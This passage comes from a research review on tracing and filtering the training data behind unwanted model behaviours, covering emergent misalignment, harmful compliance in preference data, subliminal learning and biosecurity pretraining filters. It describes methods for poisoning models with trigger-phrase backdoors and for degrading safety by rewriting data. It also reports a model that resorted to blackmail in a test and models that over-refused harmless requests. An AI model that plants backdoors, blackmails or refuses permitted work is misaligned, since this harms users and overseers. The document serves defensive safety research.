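The score is large when the training answer expresses the concept more strongly than the model's own answer would. The vector filter omits the term for the model's own answer, so it needs no generated answers. However, it can give a high score to an answer that the model would already have produced, and training on such an answer changes little.

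| Method | Seconds per 1,000 examples |
|---|---|
| Influence function | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 |
| Projection difference | 142 |
| Vector filter | 57 |

At these speeds, the vector filter would take about 16 hours to process a million examples, and Concept Influence would take about two weeks, not counting the time to approximate the Hessian. The two quick methods also need only the original model, so a developer can use them before fine-tuning.

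Kowal and colleagues tested the methods on four datasets of extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and maths answers with mistakes. Half of each dataset was harmless. They removed the highest-ranked examples and retrained Qwen2.5-7B. On all four datasets, Concept Influence reduced the "evil" score more reliably than ordinary influence functions. The quick methods did well when the training examples resembled the test questions, but the vector filter sometimes failed completely on the maths mistakes.

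Training on only the top-ranked 10% to 20% of examples could make the model more evil than training on the whole mix. For insecure code, Kowal and colleagues report that the score rose from about 1% to about 10%. Selecting the top of the ranking also removes most of the harmless half of the mix, so some increase is expected. A method can do well in this test by separating bad examples from good ones, without estimating how much the bad ones duplicate one another. Concept Influence adds up the examples' separate effects, so it can't account for this redundancy.

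They also tried removing groups of examples that shared a concept. They formed the groups with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many features that people can often interpret. For a violent answer about revenge, ordinary influence functions pointed to groups about legal terms and tax relief, which matched incidental details of the answer. Concept Influence pointed to groups about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime. Removing its highest-ranked groups also reduced the evil score more than removing those ranked highest by ordinary influence functions, especially when they removed between a quarter and four fifths of the data. The groups were broad, with the top 20% of concepts covering about 70% of the examples.

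A final experiment used OASST1, a collection of human-written conversations, roughly 2% to 3% of which are toxic. Fine-tuning on all of the English conversations raised a model's evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 on a 100-point scale and its instruction-following score from 38 to 67. Fine-tuning on the 5% that the vector filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score but an evil score of 0.8.

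Kowal and colleagues could discard 95% of the conversations without a measurable loss because so many of them taught the model the same thing, to follow instructions. When a useful skill is redundant in the data and a harmful trait is not, a developer can remove far more examples than those suspected of teaching the trait. The evil scores were low to begin with, though, so this is a much easier case than a model that misbehaves half the time.

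### Harmful compliance in preference data

Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri at Goodfire traced a narrow fault in OLMo 2 that no one had planted deliberately. Before preference training, the 7B model refused harmful requests, such as to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. Afterwards it still refused the plain request, but complied in 95% of attempts when the user added "no more than 50 words". Other instructions about length, tone or format had similar effects.

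To trace the change, they used the model's activations from before preference training, averaged over each response. For a prompt $j$ where the later model complied and the earlier one refused, they subtracted one response's activations from the other's:

$$b_j = a(\text{later response}) - a(\text{earlier response}).$$

For each training pair $i$, they did the same with the accepted and rejected responses:

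$$d_i = a(\text{accepted response}) - a(\text{rejected response}).$$

They averaged $b_j$ over 150 prompts to get a single direction, called a probe, and ranked the 378,000 pairs by the cosine similarity between $d_i$ and the probe. A high score means that preferring the accepted response pushes the model in the direction its behaviour changed. Adding the probe to the earlier model's activations made it comply with harmful requests, but only when the requests included a formatting instruction, so the probe captured the specific fault.

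In the highest-ranked pairs, the accepted response complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected one refused. Removing the top 30,000 pairs and repeating preference training reduced harmful answers by 63% on 120 prompts from real conversations that were not used to build the probe. Accuracy on maths problems and instruction following barely changed, but the model refused slightly more harmless requests.

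Xiao and Aranguri compared the probe with random removal, with a language model that judged how much more toxic the accepted response was than the rejected one, and with LESS, a method that compares gradients. The judge and LESS did better than the probe when removing the fewest pairs, but the probe did better when removing 30,000. This may be because the judge and LESS were good at finding the worst few thousand pairs but less good at finding the many others that taught the same thing. Excluding the cost of building it, the probe cost about \$30 to run, compared with \$320 for LESS and \$500 for the judge.

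Switching the accepted and rejected labels on the top 30,000 pairs reduced harmful answers by 78%, with a small loss of accuracy on maths problems. Switching is useful when many pairs teach the same behaviour. If the pairs are only removed, any similar ones that the probe missed still teach the model to comply, whereas switched pairs teach it to refuse and can offset some of those missed.

The fault may have been so widespread because the labels had a common origin. Twenty language models supplied the responses, and GPT-4o graded them to decide which to accept. A grading procedure that rewards answers for following detailed instructions could produce the same error on thousands of harmful requests.

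Xiao and Aranguri also removed pairs by source, dropping every pair that contained a response from any of four suspect models. This reduced harmful answers by 84%, but it also removed many more pairs, about 37% of the total if the 20 models supplied responses equally often. Each ranking method picked a different four models. The most effective set came from a version of the probe that scored each pair by its closest match among the 150 prompts instead of its average match, so averaging may hide sources that teach only some variants of the behaviour.

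The probe requires a known behaviour, so Xiao and Aranguri also tried to discover behaviours by clustering. They computed the similarity between every $b_j$ for a random sample of user prompts and every $d_i$ for a sample of training pairs, then grouped the rows and columns of the resulting table with Ward's method, which repeatedly merges the two statistically closest clusters. Two of the clusters involved harmful requests, one with accepted responses that complied and one with accepted responses that refused. The model had become more compliant even though part of its training data taught it to refuse. Xiao and Aranguri do not claim that clustering alone would have led them to the formatting fault.

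Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* extends this approach to predicting behaviours before training starts. Goodfire examined Dolci, a set of about 260,000 preference pairs for OLMo models, and found pairs that rewarded compliance with harmful requests presented as fiction. Ai2 (2026), which released the data, reports that these pairs explained part of the loss of safety. Changing the data or the training removed that loss while keeping similar gains in general performance. But these changes only partly reduced two other behaviours, inventing web links and praising nonsensical ideas about physics.

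### How much data each study removed

The table compares the share of the training data that each intervention affected with how much of the original behaviour remained.

| Study | Intervention | Share of training data | Behaviour remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and colleagues | Remove at random | 20% | About 100% |
| Paulo and colleagues | Remove the most influential | 20% | About 89% |
| Paulo and colleagues | Remove the most influential | 95% | About 44% |
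| Kowal and colleagues, OASST1 | Keep only the safest | 95% | About 35% |
| Goodfire | Remove the top-ranked pairs | 8% | 37% |
| Goodfire | Switch labels on the top-ranked pairs | 8% | 22% |
| Goodfire | Remove pairs from four source models | Perhaps 37% | 16% |

All 5,900 career examples were bad advice, so removing a fifth left four fifths of the bad advice in place. In the preference data, probably only a minority of pairs rewarded compliance with harmful requests, and the top 30,000 may have included most of them. The results therefore don't show that the probe is ten times as efficient as an influence function. Filter recall, the share of behaviour-teaching documents that a filter removes, is a more useful measure. It was 20% when Paulo and colleagues removed a fifth of their examples, but it is unknown for the preference data because nobody has labelled all the pairs.

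The data left after filtering also affects how the retrained model behaves. The preference data still contained pairs that taught the model to refuse harmful requests, and these would have had more effect once many of the opposing pairs were gone, whereas the career dataset contained no good advice. Even so, behaviours that were not planted are not always easy to remove. In Rosser and Lee's study of OLMo 3, filtering had little effect on most of the behaviours they tried.

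Filtering is harder when the responsible examples look harmless. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, ranked all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset, by how closely their gradients matched those of unsafe responses. Removing the top 20% and retraining reduced the success rate of an automated attack on the model's safeguards by up to 22%, and worked better than filtering with a language-model judge. Many of the removed examples looked harmless, such as failed attempts to use software tools and arithmetic problems told as stories.

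Reddy and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which He and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 100 harmless-looking examples, selected using the examples' gradients. Attacks on that model succeeded more than 70% of the time, compared with 13% after fine-tuning on 100 random examples. The Tulu 3 filtering left about 750,000 examples, and a few hundred with a strong effect would be easy to miss among them.

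## Behaviours that survive the removal of suspected documents

Paulo and colleagues knew which dataset had made their model misbehave, but most of a chat model's behaviours have no such obvious source. Rosser and Lee tried to remove seven behaviours from OLMo 3 7B by deleting the fine-tuning examples that seemed responsible. For six of them, this generally worked no better than deleting examples at random.

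### The OLMo 3 filtering study

Rosser and Lee started from the midtrained version of the model, which had not yet been fine-tuned. Repeating the full fine-tuning for every behaviour and method would have been too expensive, so they used a 1% sample of the official data, about 25,000 examples. They also trained a small set of added weights, called a LoRA adapter, instead of the whole network. This produced a rough version of the published model. It gave usable answers as an assistant 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the published model.

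They looked for behaviours by asking many questions and by using SURF, an automated search tool that Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) present in *Chunky Post-Training*. They chose seven:

- using bold type and other formatting
- presenting both sides of a question
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- leaning towards liberal political views
- favouring the positions of the Chinese Communist Party
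- telling upset users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user

For each behaviour, the researchers wrote 100 test questions and a scoring guide, and a language model graded the answers. They then ranked the training examples using four kinds of method. The first was EK-FAC. The second was a probe, a linear classifier trained on the activations of answers that strongly showed the behaviour or its opposite. The third, an activation method, compared fine-tuning's effect on the model's activations for each training example with its effect on activations for questions that bring out the behaviour. The fourth was a language-model judge that read every example, with instructions to ignore its topic and look for patterns that might encourage the behaviour indirectly.

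With the top 10% of each ranking removed before retraining, only refusal clearly fell more than it did after random removal. Removing 25% helped little more. Removing the probe's top-ranked documents seemed to reduce the use of ethical frameworks, but that retrained model also resembled the midtrained one on every other behaviour, so it had probably just failed to learn to act as an assistant.

Removing 2,500 suspected examples did not make the model tell users their feelings were valid any less often, even though such phrases were rare in the data. Only about 0.2% of the examples, or 50 of 25,000, contained "valid" together with a word like "feelings" or "concern". For presenting both sides, Rosser and Lee also removed increasingly large shares of the data. The behaviour declined at the same rate whether the examples were picked by the judge or at random.

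With 100 answers per behaviour, the test could miss moderate effects. If each answer were scored as either showing a behaviour or not, and half showed it, the difference between two models would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Noise could hide a real advantage in any single comparison, but it is less likely to explain the same failure across six behaviours and several methods.

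Rosser and Lee also trained the midtrained model on coding problems alone, and separately on reasoning and science problems alone. Both models developed the general habits, although they used less bold type and validated feelings less often than the model trained on the full sample. Refusal was the only behaviour that did not increase. When they combined the coding data with the quarter of examples that the judge or probe had ranked highest for refusal, the model began to refuse again. Refusal therefore depended on a group of examples that the methods could find.

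The researchers then kept the examples but stripped out the double asterisks that mark bold text, and the share of answers that used bold did not fall. A commenter on the post tried a quick replication and reported that stripping bold did reduce its use when applied to the right data and not just the coding data. The commenter also found that the midtrained model used bold in 69% of answers before any fine-tuning, compared with 29% in the original study. The commenter may have used different questions and warned that the replication could contain mistakes, so the bold result is uncertain.

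### A control with known harmful examples

The methods might have failed because they were bad at finding relevant examples. To check this, Rosser and Lee compared them on the financial-advice mix described earlier, half of which was harmless. They removed 6,000 of the 12,000 examples each time.

| Ranking method | Share of bad examples removed | Bad examples left | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
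| No removal | 0% | 6,000 | 18.72% |
| Random | 50.3% | 2,981 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 1,751 | 12.15% |
| Activation method | 67.6% | 1,942 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 1,417 | 2.65% |
| Language-model judge | 97.3% | 163 | 0% |
| True labels | 100% | 0 | 0% |

The judge and the probe nearly eliminated the misalignment, so they could find harmful examples in at least one dataset. The activation method left more bad examples than EK-FAC did but only half as much misalignment, which is further evidence that a filter's recall alone does not determine the result. The 163 bad examples that the judge missed caused no visible harm, probably because 5,837 harmless ones diluted them.

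The control was much easier than the main experiment because bad financial advice looks very different from ordinary conversation, and each method could remove exactly as many examples as there were bad ones. The methods could remove at most a quarter of the OLMo data, and nobody knows how many examples in it teach the model to present both sides. The control also cannot show whether a judge would recognise an example that encourages a habit without displaying it.

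### Taught or elicited

Rosser and Lee offer two explanations for the behaviours that survived. Fine-tuning may teach them through small contributions from nearly every example. Or the model may have learned them earlier, as part of the character of an assistant, and fine-tuning only brings them out by making the model play that character consistently.

If many examples each teach a habit weakly, removing some of them should reduce the habit only gradually. Suppose a model shows a habit 0.1% of the time before training on 10,000 examples, each of which raises the log-odds of the habit by 0.001. Together they raise its probability to about 96%. Removing any 1,000 of them lowers it only to 89%, and ranking the examples perfectly works no better than ranking them at random because every example contributes equally. This matches the gradual decline that Rosser and Lee saw for presenting both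 sides.

Elicitation predicts a similar result. If the model already associates a habit with being an assistant, any example that makes it act more like an assistant, even a coding problem, can bring out the habit. Examples on different subjects then substitute for one another, as in the persona explanation of emergent misalignment. The training runs on coding problems therefore do not distinguish between the two explanations.

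Testing the model before fine-tuning is more informative, but it is difficult because the midtrained model often strayed from the question and gave usable answers only 14.5% of the time. Rosser and Lee therefore started the model's reasoning with "Okay", a word it often began with anyway, and separately counted only its usable answers. These adjustments brought its behaviour closer to the fine-tuned model's, and for some habits they removed the difference entirely. Sizeable differences remained for bold type, validating feelings and refusal, and starting with "Okay" did not increase refusal at all.

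They also took answers from the published model, cut each one off just before a habit appeared, and had both the midtrained and the published model continue it. Most of the habits also appeared in the midtrained model's continuations. The exceptions were refusing and validating feelings, which fine-tuning seems to have taught.

This evidence favours elicitation for most of the seven behaviours, but that explanation fits validating feelings less well. Fine-tuning apparently taught that habit, yet removing the suspected examples did not weaken it. Perhaps many mildly sympathetic examples taught it together, and enough of them remained after filtering to sustain it.

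OLMo's training data makes elicitation more plausible. Its midtraining mix included Tülu 3, a collection from which developers adapted much of the later fine-tuning data. In a comment on the post, Kyle O'Brien of Geodesic Research, a safety research lab, wrote that much of the midtraining data resembles the final fine-tuning mix. He said that Nathan Lambert, who used to lead OLMo's post-training, had told him that the distinction between the two stages was becoming less clear. Removing fine-tuning examples may therefore leave many similar ones in the midtraining data.

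If midtraining supplies these habits, filtering should work better on a model that skipped it. Rosser and Lee tested this by fine-tuning the pretrained model directly, which took four times as much training. Filtering was somewhat more effective for the two behaviours they tried, especially for validating feelings. Training on a narrow subject also reproduced less of the full model's behaviour. But models that showed less of a habit were often worse assistants overall, so the filters may have weakened the assistant role in general instead of removing a particular habit.

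Other work suggests that some behaviours have identifiable sources in later training. Sun and colleagues predicted from the dataset alone how preference training would change OLMo 3's values, and their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.741 with the actual changes. Murray and colleagues studied behaviours that appear in the wrong context. When they asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 5+8=13, it called the sum incorrect and then gave 13 as the correct answer. Using a model trained on the public Tülu 3 data, they traced many failures of this kind to accidental patterns in particular parts of the dataset. A behaviour that depends on a specific cue is probably easier to trace than a general habit of assistants.

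Another commenter considered Rosser and Lee's finding "street knowledge", but welcomed an experiment that confirmed it. The commenter also called the post's title mildly misleading. The title says that data filtering works much worse than expected. One of the researchers replied that they associated data filtering with post-training and agreed that the work wasn't relevant to pretraining. Filters may work quite differently in pretraining, and *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that they become more effective as pretraining compute grows.

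### Traits that pass from the model that wrote the data

Modern fine-tuning data often consists of answers written by another model, called the teacher. In June 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind, including two who supervised the OLMo study, published a companion analysis of why simple filters fail on such data. They considered seven hypotheses:

- The filter removes clear examples of a trait, and the model generalises from milder ones that remain.
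- The data carries the trait in patterns unrelated to its meaning, which researchers call subliminal learning.
- The model learned a "Gemini" character in pretraining, and fine-tuning data tells it that it is Gemini.
- The remaining answers still fit an assistant with the trait better than one without it.
- The fine-tuning prompts leave open how to behave in the tested situation, so the model falls back on pretraining.
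- Certain prompts lead to strange generalisation, however good the answers to them are.
- Pretraining fixes the trait, so no choice of fine-tuning data would prevent it.

After fine-tuning, Gemini 3 Flash had three traits that a fine-tuned OLMo model did not: it expressed distress when users repeatedly told it that it was wrong, doubted that the year was 2026, and resorted to blackmail in a contrived scenario. To find the cause, researchers took 10,000 prompts from OLMo's fine-tuning data and trained the Gemini 3 Flash base model on different teachers' answers to them.

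The new model doubted the date and blackmailed when trained on answers written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, but largely did not when trained on OLMo's original answers, which came from other models. The prompts and the base model were the same, so the answers must have caused most of the difference. This rules out fixed effects of pretraining as the main cause of these two traits. Distress, by contrast, fell when the prompts changed but depended little on which model wrote the answers.

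The researchers then tried to find which answers mattered. For doubts about the date, they selected the 734 prompts where either teacher's answer mentioned a date. For blackmail, they selected 540 prompts where either answer involved role-play. The pattern was similar for both traits.

| Answers to the selected prompts | Answers to all other prompts | Trait in the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | OLMo's | Present |
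| OLMo's | Gemini's | Largely absent |
| None (prompts dropped) | Gemini's | Present |

Dropping the selected prompts had almost no effect, because Gemini's answers to the other prompts were enough to produce the trait. Replacing Gemini's answers to the selected prompts removed the trait, but this does not show that the original answers were necessary, because the replacements could offset the remaining answers, like the switched labels in Goodfire's experiment.

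The researchers point out that attribution based on removing a few examples is poorly suited to such cases, for the same reason as in version B of the ten-document example.

The experiments did not establish whether the trait survived because of milder examples or because the remaining answers still suggested the same kind of assistant. Blackmail was also difficult to test because OLMo rarely recognised the opportunity for it, so OLMo's low score may partly reflect a lack of ability. However, the model trained on OLMo's answers recognised the opportunity almost as often as the others and was the least likely to act on it.

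### Data in which no document looks harmful

A filter that reads documents one at a time cannot work if each looks harmless. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 demonstration of this by Cloud and colleagues. They instructed a model to love owls, had it generate lists of random numbers, and fine-tuned another model on them. The second model then named owls as its favourite animal, although the lists contained only numbers.

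Aden-Ali and colleagues propose a general mechanism that does not require a biased teacher to write the data. They start with an instruction $s$, such as an order to respond in Spanish, and measure how much it changes the probability a model gives to an existing response $r$ to a prompt $p$:

$$\Delta = \log \Pr(r \mid s, p) - \log \Pr(r \mid p).$$

A positive value means the response fits the instruction slightly, even if the two have no visible connection. For preference data, the method subtracts the rejected response's score from the accepted response's score and keeps the pairs with the largest differences. A model trained on pairs selected this way from a dataset with no Spanish still responded in Spanish. Similar effects occurred when the model that selected the data and the model trained on it belonged to different families.

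They explain this by treating each training example and each instruction as a vector. An example's effect on a behaviour depends on how closely the two vectors align. Most examples align very slightly with or against a given behaviour, and in an unselected dataset these effects largely cancel out. In the earlier calculation, if each of the 10,000 examples had raised or lowered the log-odds by 0.001 at random, the total change would typically have been only about 0.1, not 10. Nearly every example can therefore weakly teach the same behaviour only if the dataset has a consistent bias, which a single teacher model could introduce without anyone intending it.

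This mechanism also weakens one of Google DeepMind's conclusions. Its researchers took the transfer from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3 Flash as evidence against subliminal learning, because the two models started from different random parameters and the effect was thought to require the same ones. If hidden effects can pass between model families, different starting parameters do not rule them out.

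It can also be hard to tell whether an effect is hidden. A commenter on the OLMo study mentioned an experiment on "phantom transfer", in which a trait persisted after researchers removed every sample that seemed likely to convey it. One of the OLMo researchers suspected that the samples still had subtle differences in meaning. If the trait was a preference for Catholicism, for instance, an expert might notice that every document slightly favoured it.

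**Context confusion.** A document can also be good in its own context but teach a behaviour that is harmful in another. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, fine-tuned four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on separate datasets of 1,000 such examples. One dataset recommended choosing farm animals by sex, another encouraged researchers to keep and share data, and a third described dangerous acts such as animals jumping from cliffs. The researchers removed the few examples that a language-model judge considered misaligned.

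| Training data | Test questions | Misaligned before | Misaligned after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting animals by sex | Gender equality | 0.6–3.4% | 29.2–51.1% |
| Keeping and sharing research data | Users' privacy | 0.2–2.4% | 11.9–31.2% |
| Dangerous acts described factually | Physical safety | 6.3–25.8% | 17.0–31.4% |

The ranges cover the four models. The harm was mostly limited to the matching subject, and the models' scores on general alignment tests hardly changed. A developer who relied on those tests could therefore miss the harm.

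Bakman and colleagues wrote the test questions to resemble the training questions, which probably made the effect larger than usual. The effect shrank but did not disappear when they reworded the questions. They also found a weaker version of it in Dolly, a public fine-tuning dataset. They picked 391 harmless questions that asked the model to choose between options, such as which vehicles to avoid if one didn't want a flat tyre. Training on these made the models more likely to discriminate between groups of people than training on 391 random examples did.

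This seems to happen because the models represent the two kinds of question similarly, so training changes their responses to both. When the researchers made the representations less similar during training, misalignment fell substantially in most cases. An attribution method that starts from the harmful answers might therefore find these examples, even though a content filter would not flag them. But removing them would also remove legitimate advice about farming or research.

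Adding examples from the affected subject is more promising. On the privacy task, 50 good answers about users' data brought misalignment back to its original level. General safety examples did not reliably help, even when as many as 4,000 were added. But the developer has to know which subject is affected, and may not be able to tell from the training data alone.

### Rewriting examples instead of removing them

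If the remaining documents can compensate for the ones a developer removes, correcting the suspected documents may work better than deleting them. In the one-parameter model from earlier, ten copies of a document that teaches a harmful answer give that answer a probability of 0.966, and each copy has a gradient of only 0.034. A corrected document, which teaches the right answer to the same question, has a gradient of 0.966 in the opposite direction, about 28 times as large.

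| Copies changed | Probability of harmful answer if deleted | Probability of harmful answer if corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.966 | 0.966 |
| 1 | 0.964 | 0.880 |
| 5 | 0.944 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.500 | 0.034 |

Redundancy makes the deletion of one copy almost pointless, but it offers much less protection against a contradiction.

*Correct, Don't Delete* (Epifano, 2026) compared deleting harmful training examples with correcting them. Epifano fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 6,849 examples of bad medical advice and as many harmless conversations. He then repeated the training for the same number of steps after either deleting a random selection of the bad examples or having another model replace their answers with correct ones. With unchanged data, 28.5% of the fine-tuned model's answers to general questions were misaligned.

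| Share of bad examples changed | Misaligned if deleted | Misaligned if corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.4% | 24.8% |
| 25% | 26.8% | 19.5% |
| 50% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

Each figure is an average of only three runs, so the difference at 10% could be noise. The larger differences are more convincing. Correcting a quarter of the bad examples also worked better than deleting them in a second model and in a dataset of bad financial advice.

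Dilution does not explain why correcting bad examples worked better than deleting them. When Epifano deleted half the bad examples, bad advice made up a third of the remaining data. Correcting a quarter of them instead left the share of bad advice higher, at 37.5%, but the misalignment rate was lower. Rewording bad answers without correcting them did not help, so the correct content seems to matter.

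However, the corrections did not have to answer the same questions. When Epifano deleted a quarter of the bad examples and added correct answers to an equal number of new medical questions, misalignment fell to 23.1%. Some of the benefit therefore comes from adding good advice, and correcting the original examples appears to add a little more. In a separate experiment, Epifano trained the misaligned model further on 1,712 correct medical answers. About 2.5% of its answers were then misaligned, whether or not the questions had appeared with bad answers before. The same amount of training on general conversations left 14.9% misaligned.

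These experiments relied on knowing which examples were bad. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tested whether influence functions can choose examples to rewrite without that knowledge. They wanted four models to admit more often when a question had no known answer. For each model, they ranked the fine-tuning data with EK-FAC and changed 2.5% of the examples, taken from either end of the ranking. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had weak effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Replacing their answers with admissions of uncertainty consistently increased the behaviour, and did so more than rewriting random examples.

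Influence scores can therefore help to find training examples worth changing even when they predict the effect of deletion poorly. Luo and colleagues suggest this is because the scores find examples that are related to the behaviour but do not yet show it, so a new answer can make a difference. A score for choosing which examples to rewrite should estimate what the model would learn from the new answer as well as what it learned from the old one. In Epifano's experiment, where the bad examples were easy to recognise, a language-model judge chose better examples to correct than an attribution method did.

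Rewriting can also have side effects. When Luo and colleagues used it to make OLMo 2 7B refuse more harmful requests, the model's score on one safety test rose from 0.79 to 0.88, while deleting the same examples left it at 0.78. But its score on XSTest, which includes harmless requests that look dangerous, fell from 0.52 to 0.25 because the model refused too many of them. Rewriting examples chosen by attribution to encourage compliance lowered the safety score to 0.33, and rewriting random examples lowered it to 0.35, so an attacker who could rewrite 2.5% of the data could do nearly as much damage without attribution.

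A low rate of misaligned answers after rewriting may also be misleading. Epifano cites work by Dubiński and colleagues in which adding harmless data, or fine-tuning on it afterwards, removed emergent misalignment on the usual test questions, but the misalignment returned when prompts resembled the original harmful training data. Epifano did not test for this, so the corrected models might still give bad advice on such prompts.

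## Filtering pretraining data to keep out a capability

Changing the fine-tuning data does little to remove what a model learned in pretraining. A developer who does not want a model to know how to make a virus more infectious therefore has to keep that knowledge out of the pretraining data.

Safety filters select documents by their content, although developers could in principle use attribution to choose which ones to remove. An attribution score describes a trained model, so the developer would first have to train a model that has the unwanted capability. Scoring every document also requires a gradient for each one, which takes about as much computation as training on the whole corpus once. The classifier in the *Deep Ignorance* filter (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

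Judging documents by content also avoids the leave-one-out problem, because a classifier scores each document independently of what the model could have learned from the others. If ten documents describe the same technique, all ten get a high score, and adding a hundred more doesn't lower those scores.

But content is only a proxy for influence, as Rathi and Radford acknowledge in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. Some text about a subject teaches a model little, and some text that improves a capability isn't obviously about it. Rathi and Radford suggest filtering directly by influence as future work, but with the usual influence scores this would bring back the problem that redundant documents each score close to zero.

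### The recall a filter needs

Redundancy still matters for a content filter, because the documents it misses can teach the capability without the ones it removed. Suppose that $m$ documents teach a capability and that any $k$ of them are enough. A filter with recall $r$ leaves $(1-r)m$ of them in the corpus, so the developer needs

$$(1-r)\,m < k, \qquad \text{or} \qquad r > 1 - \frac{k}{m}.$$

If $m$ is 10,000 and $k$ is 250, recall has to be above 97.5%. A filter with 95% recall would leave 500 documents, twice as many as the model needs. In version B of the ten-document example, recall above 70% is enough.

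| Documents that teach the capability | Recall needed if 250 are enough | Recall needed if 2,500 are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Above 75% | No filter needed |
| 10,000 | Above 97.5% | Above 75% |
| 100,000 | Above 99.75% | Above 97.5% |
| 1,000,000 | Above 99.975% | Above 99.75% |

High recall is also hard to verify. If a filter catches every one of 120 hazardous test documents, the developer can be 95% confident that its recall is above about 97.5%. To establish 99.975% in the same way, the developer would need about 12,000 test documents with no misses. The test documents also have to resemble the hazardous ones in the corpus, which is doubtful if the developer found them by searching for obvious examples.

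A developer can raise recall by removing more borderline documents, but this also removes more harmless ones. In a corpus of a billion documents, a filter that wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones removes about ten million of them. If only 10,000 documents are hazardous, more than 99.8% of what the filter removes is harmless. But the filter removes only about 1% of the corpus, which a developer with plenty of data may accept.

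The sharp threshold is a simplification. A model's knowledge of a subject improves gradually as it trains on more text about it, and most capabilities consist of many facts. Suppose that 1,000 facts each appear in ten documents, for 10,000 documents in all, and that a filter misses documents at random. The table shows the share of facts the model would still learn.

| Filter recall | One document is enough to learn a fact | Three documents are needed |
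|---|---|---|
| 90% | 65% | 7% |
| 97.5% | 22% | 0.2% |
| 99% | 10% | 0.01% |

Whether 97.5% recall is good enough therefore depends on how many documents the model needs to learn each fact. Real filters also miss some kinds of documents more than others. For instance, a classifier trained on scientific papers might miss most forum posts, so a fact that appears mainly in forum posts would remain in the training data.

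### How many documents are enough

The figure of 250 comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

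The attack worked at every model size with 250 planted documents, but not with 100. Training the largest models on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest made little difference. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. If a corpus contained 10,000 such documents, a filter would need a recall between 97.5% and 99% to leave fewer than the threshold number, which lies between 100 and 250.

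Souly and colleagues found the same pattern for a trigger that made a model switch from English to German. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Success depended mainly on the number of planted examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

Learning ordinary knowledge may take more or fewer documents than the 250 that were enough to plant a trigger. The trigger phrase appears almost nowhere else in the corpus, so other documents hardly ever contradict the planted ones, which all teach the same simple rule. Documents about virology each cover a few of many facts, so learning the subject probably takes far more than 250 of them. But a model that has read a lot of general biology may need only a few documents to learn one more fact. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more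 data.

The CATT benchmark gives a rough idea of how many documents it takes to teach a model a single fact. Five were enough to teach an invented function, but the model had trained on each one about 40 times. In pretraining, a model usually sees a document once or a few times, so five might not be enough.

### Deep Ignorance

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether filtering could keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of a language model. They used a two-stage filter:

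1. A blocklist flags any document with at least two terms from a list that a language model compiled from 24,453 papers on relevant biology. It flagged 8.42% of the pretraining documents.
2. A classifier, which the researchers had trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, reads the flagged documents and decides which ones to remove.

The second stage, a classifier, keeps harmless documents that mention pathogens from being removed. In the midtraining data, it cleared nearly half of the documents the blocklist had flagged. But the classifier only checks documents the blocklist flags, so the filter's recall can't be higher than the blocklist's.

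The researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. The strong filter removed everything on the blocklist from both pretraining and midtraining data. The weak filter did the same in pretraining but used both the blocklist and the classifier in midtraining. The researchers designed both filters to remove too much rather than too little, which is sensible given how much recall matters. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the classifier had 98% recall and 44% precision, so more than half of what it removed was harmless. It also reports that this removed over 8% of the data, which matches the share removed by the blocklist alone, so the recall and precision figures may describe the blocklist instead.

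O'Brien and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions that are harmless themselves but require related knowledge. Some of the questions are easy to guess, and always picking the longest of the four choices gets 46% right. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. Their general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension showed no apparent decline.

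The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by fine-tuning them on the relevant papers. The filtering withstood up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of this fine-tuning, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards applied after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal activations when a hazardous topic comes up.

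Filtering failed when the knowledge was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that were hard for non-experts but easy for anyone who had the abstract of the relevant paper. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. A filtered model with a search tool could therefore use hazardous information it had never learned, although the researchers point out that a person with the same tool could find it too.

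Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models made them fail even with the abstract in the prompt. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

When a hazardous passage is one sentence in an otherwise harmless document, a document filter must either keep the sentence or discard the whole document. Short passages can matter. GPT-2, for example, picked up some basic French from quotations in English web pages. Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens.

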